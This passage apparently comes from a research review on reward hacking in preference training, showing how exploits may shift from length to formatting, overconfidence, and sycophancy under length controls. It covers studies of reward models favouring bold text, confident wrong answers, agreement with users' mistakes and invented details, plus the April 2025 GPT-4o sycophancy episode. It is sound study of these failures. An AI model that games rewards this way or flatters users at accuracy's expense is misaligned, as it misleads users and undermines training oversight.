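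In both rows with redirection, the second feature falls, so the proof's term "substitution" covers a case in which the policy uses the other exploit less. This is a flaw in the label and doesn't affect the theorem. Changing the correlation from +0.5 to −0.5 makes the second feature rise by 0.5, and the audit scores still don't change.

The theorem shows that audits can fail, but not how often they do. An audit set that closely resembles the reference policy's answers is more informative than one built from other models' outputs. Lamparth and colleagues point out that if the audit answers come from the reference policy itself, a developer who knows β can weight each answer by exp(reward/β) to estimate what the optimized policy would write.

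That estimate becomes unreliable when optimization is strong, because almost all the importance weight falls on a few extreme answers. In the linear example with reward weights of (3, 1, 1) and β = 1, a million reference answers provide about as much information as 17 answers from the optimized policy, by the usual formula for effective sample size.

A companion theorem shows that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring both optimized policies, given the true reward and a stated list of spurious features. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by these measurements. The theorem specifies the evidence developers need, but it doesn't make true quality easier to measure. If the judge of quality favors confident answers as much as the reward model does, a harmful rise in confidence can look like an improvement.

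Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers use the corrected reward in best-of-N or a short training run, and report changes in quality and at least in length, confidence and sycophancy. The judge of quality should be independent of the reward. They also recommend using at least two reference policies from different model families, because in their proof, changing only the reference policy produces four outcomes. Developers should also report the standard deviation of the rewards before and after the control, because ranking tests don't detect changes in scale.

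If quality falls, they suggest trying weaker versions of the control, such as removing only a quarter or half of the reward for length. If one of these works better than no control, the full control was too strong and the developer can weaken it. If none does, they conclude that the control removed information about quality. In the linear case, the loss is proportional to the strength of the control, so when longer answers are better, every partial version also lowers quality.

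A finding of no substitution applies only to the features that were measured. Someone who measures only length, confidence and sycophancy could still miss a change in the policy's use of jargon.

### Curved rewards and averages

The formula −a · Σ(1,j) / β depends on linear rewards and normally distributed features. A more general rule holds without either assumption. As a developer gradually reduces the weight on length, the average of feature j falls at a rate equal to the covariance of length and feature j, divided by β. This is the covariance across the current policy's answers to the same prompt, so it can change as the policy changes.

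The effect of a length control on another feature can therefore reverse as the control gets stronger. Suppose lists become more common as answers grow from one paragraph to a page, but the longest answers are continuous prose. A policy trained on a strong length reward writes mostly very long answers, so a weak control would make lists more common by shortening some answers to a page. A stronger control would make most answers short and lists rare. Two developers who tested different strengths could report opposite effects.

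When the reward is curved in length, the effect of the control also depends on the audit set. Lamparth and colleagues add the square of length to the reward, so that it is lowest for answers slightly shorter than average and rises in both directions. The control fits a linear weight for length on the audit answers and subtracts that part of the reward. With the same reward model and reference policy, two audit sets give opposite results. When the audit answers are of average length, the fitted weight is 1.0, and subtracting the length term lowers the second feature by 0.15 and true quality by 0.10, which is harmful substitution. When the audit answers are 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the fitted weight is −1.4, so the control adds a reward for length. The second feature then rises by 0.21 and true quality by 0.14, which is success with redirection.

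Some features cannot vary independently of length. Lamparth and colleagues give the example of exclamation marks, since a short answer can hold only so many. Lists and headers are limited in the same way. A 20-word answer has no room for ten bullet points, so a strong length control reduces their number however the reward model scores them. The number of bullet points per 100 words can still rise while the total falls. Confidence and sycophancy have no such mechanical link to length, so changes in them are easier to interpret.

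The outcome table also relies on averages, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge. A control could make a model more flattering toward people who ask about their own writing and more curt with people who ask about their health. If the two changes cancel out, average sycophancy stays the same and the table shows no drift. Measuring the feature separately for different kinds of prompt would reveal both changes.

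A measured drift is never exactly zero, so the developer needs a margin for random error. Lamparth and colleagues suggest basing the margin on the standard error of each measurement and counting it as redirection if any feature drifts outside its margin. They accept that this produces more false alarms as the list of features grows. With 20 independent features and 95% margins, a control that changed none of them would still appear to redirect the policy about 64% of the time. A longer list makes it easier to catch an exploit that moved, but if only one feature drifts unexpectedly, the developer needs a second training run to confirm it.

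## Lists, bold text and stock phrasing

Formatting is easy to produce, so it is an obvious candidate for the next exploit once extra length no longer raises the reward. To support the claim that exploitation shifts from length to formatting, a study has to show that a length control causes formatting to increase, not just that formatting increases during training.

### Formatting in preferred answers

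Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted seven patterns in preference data: length, bold text, lists, emoji, exclamation marks, links and agreeable openings such as "Sure, here are". The table gives the share of answers with each pattern in about 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons judged by people and about 170,000 AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4.

| | People: preferred | People: rejected | GPT-4: preferred | GPT-4: rejected |
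|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Bold | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| List | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Agreeable opening | 7.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| Emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Link | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

The team concludes that people and GPT-4 both favour bold text, lists, exclamation marks and agreeable openings, and that GPT-4's preferences are typically stronger. This holds for bold text and lists in the team's results, but people favour exclamation marks more strongly than GPT-4 does.

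None of these comparisons holds length fixed. The answers people preferred were 20% longer than the ones they rejected, and the answers GPT-4 preferred were 36% longer. Longer answers have more room for lists. The same problem appears in one of the paper's examples, where two models were asked for five countries that start with S. One wrote a sentence beginning with "Sure" and then a numbered list, while the other wrote five names separated by commas. GPT-4 preferred the first answer, which was also longer and had a friendlier opening.

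A second weakness of the GPT-4 figures is that one answer in every AlpacaEval pair comes from the same GPT-4 baseline. If that baseline beats most of the 258 other models and uses more bold than they do, bold will be common among preferred answers even if the judge ignores it. Arena's regression is better evidence of what human voters prefer, and lists have only a small effect in it when length is equal.

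### The same answer with and without a pattern

To isolate the effect of format, Zhang's team took answers that contained a pattern and removed only the pattern, making 200 pairs for each pattern. A judge that ignores format should choose the version with the pattern 50% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Removing bold, lists, emoji or exclamation marks barely changes the answer's length, while removing a link or an opening shortens it by a few words. The table shows how often GPT-4 and six open preference models chose the version with the pattern.

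| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Agreeable opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Pairwise-model | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |
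| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% | 58.0% | 21.0% |

Two of the list figures are uncertain. The paper's detailed counts imply 71% for GPT-4 and 82% for Zephyr.

Every judge except Zephyr favoured bold, but the judges disagreed about most other patterns. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately and combines them, was neutral on lists and marked answers down for links, exclamation marks and agreeable openings. FsfairX scored the version with emoji lower in 85% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe FsfairX as unbiased on emoji and exclamation marks, but by their own 50% standard it is biased against both. The results show that preference models react to format, often strongly, but do not always reward it.

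*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) also found opposite effects of formatting, which lowered scores from one Skywork reward model and raised scores from ArmoRM. The test used only two pairs of answers, so it adds little evidence.

A preference for format can also outweigh a difference in content. In one example, GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about how long a shadow a 60-meter building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both gave the correct length, about 148.5 meters, and GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous answer. When the team added bold to the less rigorous one, GPT-4 preferred that instead. The paper gives two examples of such reversals, which don't establish how often they happen.

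Zhang and colleagues did not show the edited pairs to people, so their evidence on human preferences still doesn't separate the effect of format from that of length. Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewritten pairs that varied structure as well as wording, which gives better evidence that surface features sway reward models more than people.

### How little data creates the preference

Zhang's team next measured how many biased comparisons it takes to make a reward model favour a format. They took a set of comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed every pair with bold text or lists. They then added pairs in which the two answers differed only in format and the formatted one was labelled as better. The table shows how often the resulting reward model chose the formatted version in the 200 test pairs.

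| Biased pairs added | Chooses bold | Chooses lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the team removed any, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. So few pairs can have a large effect because format is the only possible explanation for the label in each one. In an ordinary pair, the answers also differ in many other ways.

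Reward models can learn to prefer formatting without deliberately biased pairs. One trained on the same kind of data, with the formatted answers left in, chose the answer with bold text in 89% of test pairs and the one with a list in 92.5%, more often than any model trained on biased pairs. In a standard version of UltraFeedback, 35% of preferred answers and 28% of rejected ones contain a list. As with length, a mild imbalance in the data was enough to produce a consistent preference.

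These win rates don't measure the size of the reward gap, which also affects what a policy learns. If a reward model added 0.01 points for every list and otherwise scored responses equally, the response with the list would win 100% of the time.

The team also adapted ODIN's two reward heads to formatting by replacing length with the number of bold words or list items. Bold is so rare that many training batches contain none, which makes the correlation loss unstable, so they grouped the pairs that contain a pattern and applied the loss only to them. The corrected model chose bold in 50.5% of test pairs and lists in 53%. Its accuracy stayed about the same on most of RewardBench and rose on reasoning. Deleting every pair with bold or lists also removed the preference, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy in all four categories. Both corrections target format, so these results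 don't show how a length correction would affect it.

### Formatting under optimization

Zhang and colleagues then optimized policies against the biased reward models. For best-of-N sampling, they generated up to 256 answers per prompt with Llama-3-8B-it and kept the one that scored highest under a reward model biased towards both bold and lists. The share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

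These increases are modest for a reward model that scored the formatted version higher in at least 80% of edited pairs. With 256 samples, most prompts that allow a list should produce at least one answer with a list and one without, so the shares would probably have risen much further if format had decided the choice. Differences in content or length must have outweighed the formatting bonus in most cases.

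For DPO, the team sampled five answers to each of 59,000 prompts and trained on the best and worst. Bold and lists both became more common under all four reward models, including the one with no planted bias. That model had almost no preference for lists in the edited pairs, scoring the version with a list higher 51% of the time, yet lists still spread. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that filtering the data does not fully remove the bias. Lists may instead have spread because they tend to accompany something else the model rewards, such as length or completeness. The paper does not report how long the trained policies' answers were, so its results cannot separate the two explanations.

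Another experiment started from Llama-3-8B-SFT, which used almost no bold. All the trained models in the table used the reward model biased towards both patterns. The last two columns show the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval and accuracy on the GSM8K math problems.

| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
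| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

One and three rounds of DPO used the same total number of prompts, but each new round drew fresh answers from the latest policy. If 0.37% of answers contain bold and the occurrences are independent, only about 2% of prompts have a bold answer among five samples, so the first round offers few chances to learn that bold is rewarded. If 4.2% of answers contain bold, about 19% of prompts have one. The team also reset the reference policy after every round, so the KL penalty did not count drift from earlier rounds. In the exact solution, three rounds with the same β and reward have the same optimum as a single round with a third of that β.

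This result did not require the planted bias either. The team also measured a model that other researchers had trained from the same starting point with several rounds of DPO and no planted pairs. It used bold in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%.

It is hard to tell how much of this training was reward hacking. The length-controlled win rate tripled over three rounds of DPO and math accuracy rose slightly, so the answers probably improved. But AlpacaEval's judge is also based on GPT-4 Turbo, which chose bold in about 90% of the edited pairs. Correcting for length does not remove that preference, so some of the higher win rate may come from formatting.

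### The style of particular models

Some habits of phrasing are harder to count than lists. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour answers that sound like a particular language model. For each answer y to a prompt x, they computed

s_m(x, y) = log P_m(y | x) / (length of y in bytes),

which is higher when language model m finds the wording more predictable. They then subtracted the median of the same quantity across nine other language models. The difference is positive when an answer is more typical of m than of the others. Subtracting the median matters because plain, common wording is predictable to every model.

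The team correlated this measure with five reward models' scores on 4,800 answers that 24 language models wrote in response to real users' prompts. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had at least one of 0.2 or more. The strongest was 0.37, between the smallest Skywork reward model and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As a rough guide, squaring the correlations suggests that style accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, and for 4% to 16% with the most strongly favoured or disfavoured models.

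All five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but they did not consistently favour the models they were built on. Skywork-Llama-8B's scores had a correlation of 0.19 with the style of its base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the smallest Skywork model, the correlation with the style of its base, Qwen3-0.6B, was −0.05.

The correlations do not prove that the reward models respond to style itself. Answers that resemble the output of a capable recent model may be better, and two Skywork reward models gave noticeably lower scores to answers typical of the older Llama 2. Dividing by the number of bytes keeps answers from looking improbable just because they are long, but it does not control for length in the comparison with reward. Fein and colleagues did not train policies on these rewards, so their results show an association that optimization might exploit.

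A developer would also find this preference hard to correct, since there is no simple count to penalize. Fein and colleagues class it among the biases that removing one direction from the reward model cannot fix. Their evidence is mixed, because removing a single direction brought a style classifier's accuracy close to chance in four of the five reward models, much as it did for length.

### Automated searches for rewarded features

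In most such tests, researchers choose the features in advance, so they can miss preferences that nobody thought of. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automates the search. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the method rewrites answers to add a candidate feature without changing their length, then compares the reward model's scores with the preferences of a strong language model acting as judge. Wang and colleagues applied it to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Fein and colleagues call Skywork-Llama-8B.

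Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favoured 10 that the judge disliked. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation attributed to a named official. Since the rewrites preserved length, a preference for longer answers cannot explain the result.

Wang and coauthors caution that a trained policy won't necessarily learn every such bias. For example, a language model almost never writes triple spaces, so training has little to amplify. Invented details are a more realistic danger, since language models already produce them.

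### Formatting before and after a length control

These studies give good evidence that reward models respond to formatting and phrasing at fixed length, and that formatting can become more common under optimization. None of them shows that a length control caused such an increase, because none compares two policies that differ only in a length control, though two come close.

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers trained further on data meant to counter length and other biases. In the edited pairs, its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%, while its preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%. Of the six patterns, four moved closer to 50% and two moved away. The rise for lists is too large to be sampling error in 200 pairs, and it is the kind of change that would precede migration. But the correction for length may not have caused it, since the new data targeted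 several biases at once. The scores are also for a fixed set of answers, not for answers from a trained policy.

The other case that nearly tests this is the independently trained model that used bold in 41.5% of its answers. Zhang and colleagues mention that its developers' method penalizes length when it scores the policy's samples. If the penalty applied to this model, it used bold this often despite a length control. Without a matching run that left out the penalty, there is no way to tell how the penalty affected the use of bold, if at all.

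Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough about other features of the trained policy to rule out that the correction had shifted the bias onto them. Their own experiment with a length penalty did not measure formatting, which they list among the features that could have changed.

The effect of a length control probably depends on the format. Short answers have little room for lists. An agreeable opening also adds words. The one in the example about countries has 11, which would lower the score by 0.033 points at the penalty of 0.003 per word used earlier. In another of the paper's examples, two models both answered "Arts & Culture" and GPT-4 preferred the one that put it in bold. Bold adds only the few tokens that mark it, so a length control leaves that bonus almost untouched. If exploits do shift to formatting,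 they are therefore more likely to appear in bold than in lists, and a study that counted only lists could miss them.

The missing comparison may not require new training. Park and colleagues, the ODIN team and Huang and colleagues all trained policies with and without a length control from the same starting model. If they kept the answers, someone could compare the share that contain bold text or lists, and the number of list items per 100 words, with and without the control. With one answer to each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts in each set, the standard error of the difference between two shares near 50% is at most about 2.5 points. That is small enough to detect changes as large as those Zhang and colleagues found after three rounds of DPO, but separating the effect of the control from chance differences between runs would take several training runs per setting.

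## Hedging, confidence and flattery

Hedging seems an unlikely replacement for padding, even though caveats are easy to write and make an answer sound careful. An exploit can only move to a feature that the reward favours, and most of the reward models that researchers have tested penalize hedging and favour confidence. If exploits move towards confidence, answers should become blunter.

### How reward models score a hedged answer

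Fein and colleagues also tested their five reward models on four sets of questions with known answers, including school math and general knowledge. They wrote each answer both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." A reward model that can do the task should score a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

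The table's first column of figures shows how often each reward model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer, as a simple average over the four sets. The next shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when only the right answer contained a hedge, and the last shows the same loss after a correction.

| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong answer to plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Loss after correction |
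|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

All five models preferred wrong answers without a hedge, and hedging the right answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Skywork-Llama-8B scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one in more than half of all comparisons.

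The penalty for hedging depends little on whether the reward model can answer the question. On math questions they got wrong, the four newer models still scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged one at least 99% of the time. The one exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers. It scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher in 63% of pairs. For right answers, it scored the plain version higher 85% of the time on questions it could answer, but only 24% of the time on the others, which is roughly how a good reward model should behave.

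Length is unlikely to explain the penalty. Skywork-Llama-8B lost 27 points from the hedge, which adds only seven words, but less than eight from about 300 words added to a correct math solution. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

The correction removes one direction from the reward model, as the team did for length. It brought the average loss close to zero and left accuracy on RewardBench2 at 70.1%. Averaged over the four sets, every model then scored plain wording higher on questions it had got right and hedged wording higher on those it had got wrong. This is good evidence that the original penalty was a bias and not a judgement about quality, at least for this one stock phrase. The test did not cover more specific caveats that also carry information, such as a warning that a drug trial included only adults.

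### Stated confidence

Reward models also give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence rating from 0 to 10 to each answer in pairs from RewardBench. They drew high ratings at random from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3, so the ratings were unrelated to quality. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this rating, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair. When the better answer had a low rating and the worse one a high rating, the models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they did without ratings. High and low ratings are about the same length, so length cannot explain the preference.

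Trained policies show the same tendency. Leng and colleagues asked two language models, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, to rate their confidence on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, before and after that training. The ratings were spread across the scale before training, but most were near the top afterwards. In the team's own runs, ordinary PPO training generally improved accuracy but made stated confidence a worse guide to it. Preference training can therefore produce overconfidence even without a length penalty.

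The team proposed two remedies. The first trains the reward model on copies of the same answer with different confidence ratings. If the answer won its original comparison, the copy with the high rating counts as better, and if it lost, the copy with the low rating does. This teaches the reward model to match confidence to preference, which is only a rough guide to accuracy because a losing answer can still be correct.

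The second remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes the score during PPO:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5).

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence line, r̄ is a running average of such rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 0.4. An answer that scores 1.0 gets 1.48 if it states a confidence of 0.9, but 0.64 if it states 0.2. An answer that scores only 0.1 gets −0.14 if it states 0.9 and 0.28 if it states 0.2, so low confidence earns the higher reward. One weakness is that the running average covers many different prompts. If a reward model gives high scores to every answer on an easy topic, the formula rewards high confidence there even when the answer is wrong.

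Both remedies reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy. On math problems, the first cut the average gap for a Llama model by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary PPO and raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

Fein and colleagues ran a similar test with the words "low", "medium" and "high". They measured the correlation between the confidence level each reward model preferred and whether the model had chosen the right answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B's response to confidence had already carried useful information, and the full correction removed much of it. At half strength, the correction didn't lower the correlation in any of the five models.

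There is weak evidence against a general preference for confidence among reward models. In Nadaf's small test, which used two pairs of answers, ArmoRM rewarded confidence but an older Skywork model penalized it. Nadaf also shifted the Skywork model's internal representation along directions meant to represent various concepts. The reward rose along both the "confidence" and "hedging" directions, so they probably captured something other than those concepts.

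The preference for confident answers seems to begin with human annotators. Lamparth and colleagues cite studies in which annotators marked down expressions of uncertainty and were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. Annotators may therefore prefer a wrong answer because it sounds sure.

### What a length penalty does to caveats

A length penalty can reinforce this preference because hedges add words. At the earlier penalty of 0.003 points per word and β = 0.1, the seven-word hedge reduces the reward by 0.021 points, which cuts the hedge's odds by about 19%. A 60-word paragraph of caveats reduces the reward by 0.18 points, which cuts the paragraph's odds by more than 80%.

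Removing a reward for length can also discourage hedging, even without a length penalty. Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.3 for expressing doubt and adds 0.005 per word regardless of quality. The length bonus for a 60-word caveat exactly offsets the penalty for doubt, so training neither favours nor discourages the caveat. If a developer removes the bonus, the caveat lowers the reward by 0.3, and at β = 0.1 its odds fall by a factor of about 20.

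Both effects require more cautious answers to be longer. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that models can write more when they are uncertain, adding qualifications and elaboration. They therefore expected a length penalty to discourage hedging, and stated confidence did rise in their training run with such a penalty. The direction could differ for a reward model built for another purpose, such as counseling, where a cautious tone may earn a higher score.

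Many models advise the reader to consult a professional whatever the question, and the reader loses little when that advice is removed. Removing a caveat does harm when it would have helped the reader see which claims to check. Counting hedging words does not distinguish these cases, so a study also has to measure whether the confidence that remains matches accuracy.

### Flattery before length controls

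Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It was a known problem before developers commonly corrected for length. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that models trained with RLHF tended to give answers that matched users' stated views. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five commercial AI assistants.

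They also looked for the source of sycophancy in the preference data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and the effect remained after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Reward models trained on human preferences sometimes scored a sycophantic answer higher than a truthful one.

The companies behind those assistants may have used length controls without describing them. But length controls only correct the reward, so they cannot explain why human annotators favoured agreement. It therefore seems more likely that flattery was already an exploit than that length controls created it, though they could still have made it more common.

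### Agreement with a wrong answer

Current reward models still favour responses that agree with the user. For each reward model, Fein and colleagues selected questions it answered correctly, then added the user's suggested answer to the prompt. Ideally, a reward model would always favour agreement when the suggestion is correct and disagreement when it is wrong.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
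|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Even the best model accepted the user's mistake in almost a quarter of cases, on questions it could otherwise answer. AllenAI's model is the clearest case of sycophancy, since it accepted almost all correct suggestions and most wrong ones. DeBERTa's result is harder to interpret because the model had chosen the right answer to every selected question, but did so only 60% of the time once the user suggested that answer. Its scores evidently change with the wording of the prompt for reasons unrelated to agreement, and it may have got some of the selected questions right by luck.

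The method that worked for hedging did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other problem. Users are often right, so agreement is a useful signal of quality for a reward model. In the hedging test, the same phrase appeared before both right and wrong answers, so the reward model could ignore it without losing information about quality. Correcting sycophancy requires ignoring the user's opinion only when it is wrong, so the reward model has to identify the correct answer and give it more weight than the user's opinion.

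### From annotators' choices to a sycophantic policy

Shapira and colleagues trace how a preference for agreement passes from annotators to a trained model. They consider a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and compare answers that endorse the belief with answers that correct it. For each pair made up of one answer of each kind, let P be the probability that annotators prefer the endorsing answer. The bias in the data is then

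B = average of log[P / (1 − P)].

If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the annotators' choices exactly, B equals the average reward gap between endorsing and correcting answers. Under very light optimization, sycophancy rises when B is positive. If the formula is only approximate, the gap is still positive if B is large enough relative to the approximation error.

Because B is an average of log-odds, a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose annotators compare ten endorsing answers with corrections. They prefer each of the first nine to its correction 60% of the time. The tenth repeats a dangerous medical claim, and they prefer it only 1% of the time. Overall, they choose the endorsing answer in 54% of comparisons, but B is about −0.09, so corrections get the higher average reward.

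Stronger optimization reverses this. If half the reference policy's answers endorse the belief, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 endorses it about 98% of the time. That policy almost never gives the dangerous answer, but it gives the nine mildly preferred ones far more often.

The team measured these gaps with public reward models. They added a user's mistaken view to factual questions in one of two ways. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted doubt. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to endorse the mistake and 64 after being told to correct it.

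The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the correcting answers had it on the rest. As N grew in best-of-N sampling, sycophancy increased on prompts where the endorsing answers had the higher average reward and decreased on the others, as expected. The team had measured these differences in average reward on answers from a different model, which makes this a fairer test than using the same answers twice. The model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

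As with padding, the effect also depends on the reference policy and is greatest when the model is uncertain. This may be why sycophancy is a particular problem on questions where the model's knowledge is unreliable.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty λ from every endorsing answer when the user is wrong. In the notation used here, the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising is

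λ = β · log(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if that number is negative. As before, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over answers with and without the property, in this case endorsement. In the medical example, λ is about 0.39. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference policy, the corrected one has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce.

They did not train a model with this penalty, although Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a similar signal. To apply the penalty, the developer needs a detector that recognizes both the user's mistake and the model's endorsement of it. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model can endorse a view through selective framing, which is hard to distinguish from neutrality, and that optimization may exploit the detector's errors. A policy could then stop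 saying "you're right" and leave out the evidence against the user instead, so the penalty could change the form of the flattery without removing it.

### Shorter replies that take the user's side

A length control could affect sycophancy if agreeable answers differ in length from critical ones. Lamparth and colleagues examined this using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a conflict. They kept only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Eight language models from five developers had written 14,375 replies to these posts, and a language-model judge had marked whether each reply endorsed what the poster did.

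Endorsing replies were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the post (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). In a separate query, the models had also given a simple verdict on each post. Replies from models that found the poster not at fault were 15 characters shorter, but the interval ran from 30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer, so the verdict was not reliably linked to reply length.

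The two measures agreed on only 72% of replies. One likely reason the results differ is that the judge labeled the same text whose length the team measured, while the verdict came from a separate query. A model can declare someone at fault when asked for a verdict and still write a supportive reply.

Endorsing replies are plausibly shorter because criticizing someone's behavior usually requires reasons, some tact and an account of the other person's side, while agreement can stop after a few sympathetic sentences. A difference of 124.5 characters is about 20 words, so a penalty of 0.003 per word with β = 0.1 would raise the odds of an endorsing reply by about 80% relative to a critical one.

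But these data are observational and mostly reflect differences between models responding to the same post, so they do not show that a length control would have this effect. The link could be weaker or reversed among one model's answers to a single post, which are what matter in training. In the training run where a length penalty raised stated confidence, Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in how often the model gave in to a user's objections.

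Other evidence suggests the opposite. Lamparth and colleagues describe work by Beigi and colleagues in which training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also increased the other. If the two are linked in training, a length control could make flattery rarer. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as flattery. Compliments and enthusiastic openings make an answer longer, but siding with the user can make it shorter. A length penalty could remove the praise from an answer but leave its bad advice, and a study that measured only praise would record an improvement.

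### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a model becoming more sycophantic is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. Users found it excessively flattering. It also validated doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

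OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

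An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below an honest one, while a new signal, user ratings, scores it 0.5 above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.14 lower overall. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher, and optimization starts to favour it. Neither signal has changed, and user ratings may be useful on most other questions.

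User ratings may be especially prone to this problem, because the person who gives a thumbs-up also wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards favour sycophancy more when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, since people who hold a misconception tend to prefer answers that repeat it. The conjecture is untested, but it is consistent with OpenAI's remark that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

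OpenAI's checks before release also missed the change. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The trial relied on the same kind of short-term approval as the new reward signal, so it was poorly suited to finding the problem.

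Neither account mentions a length control or any attempt to shorten answers. OpenAI did not publish its full set of reward signals, so one of them may have involved length, but its explanation does not depend on length. The episode is therefore evidence that changing the balance of a reward can increase flattery that another part of the reward had suppressed, but not that a length control can do so.

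## Experiments that remove one exploit and keep optimizing

Lamparth and colleagues trained the same model with and without a length penalty, and measured the length, stated confidence, factual accuracy and sycophancy of its answers. Their runs are the most direct evidence that a length penalty can change answers in ways other than length.

### A length penalty and stated confidence

The team started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and trained it with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. The full reward was

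r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100,

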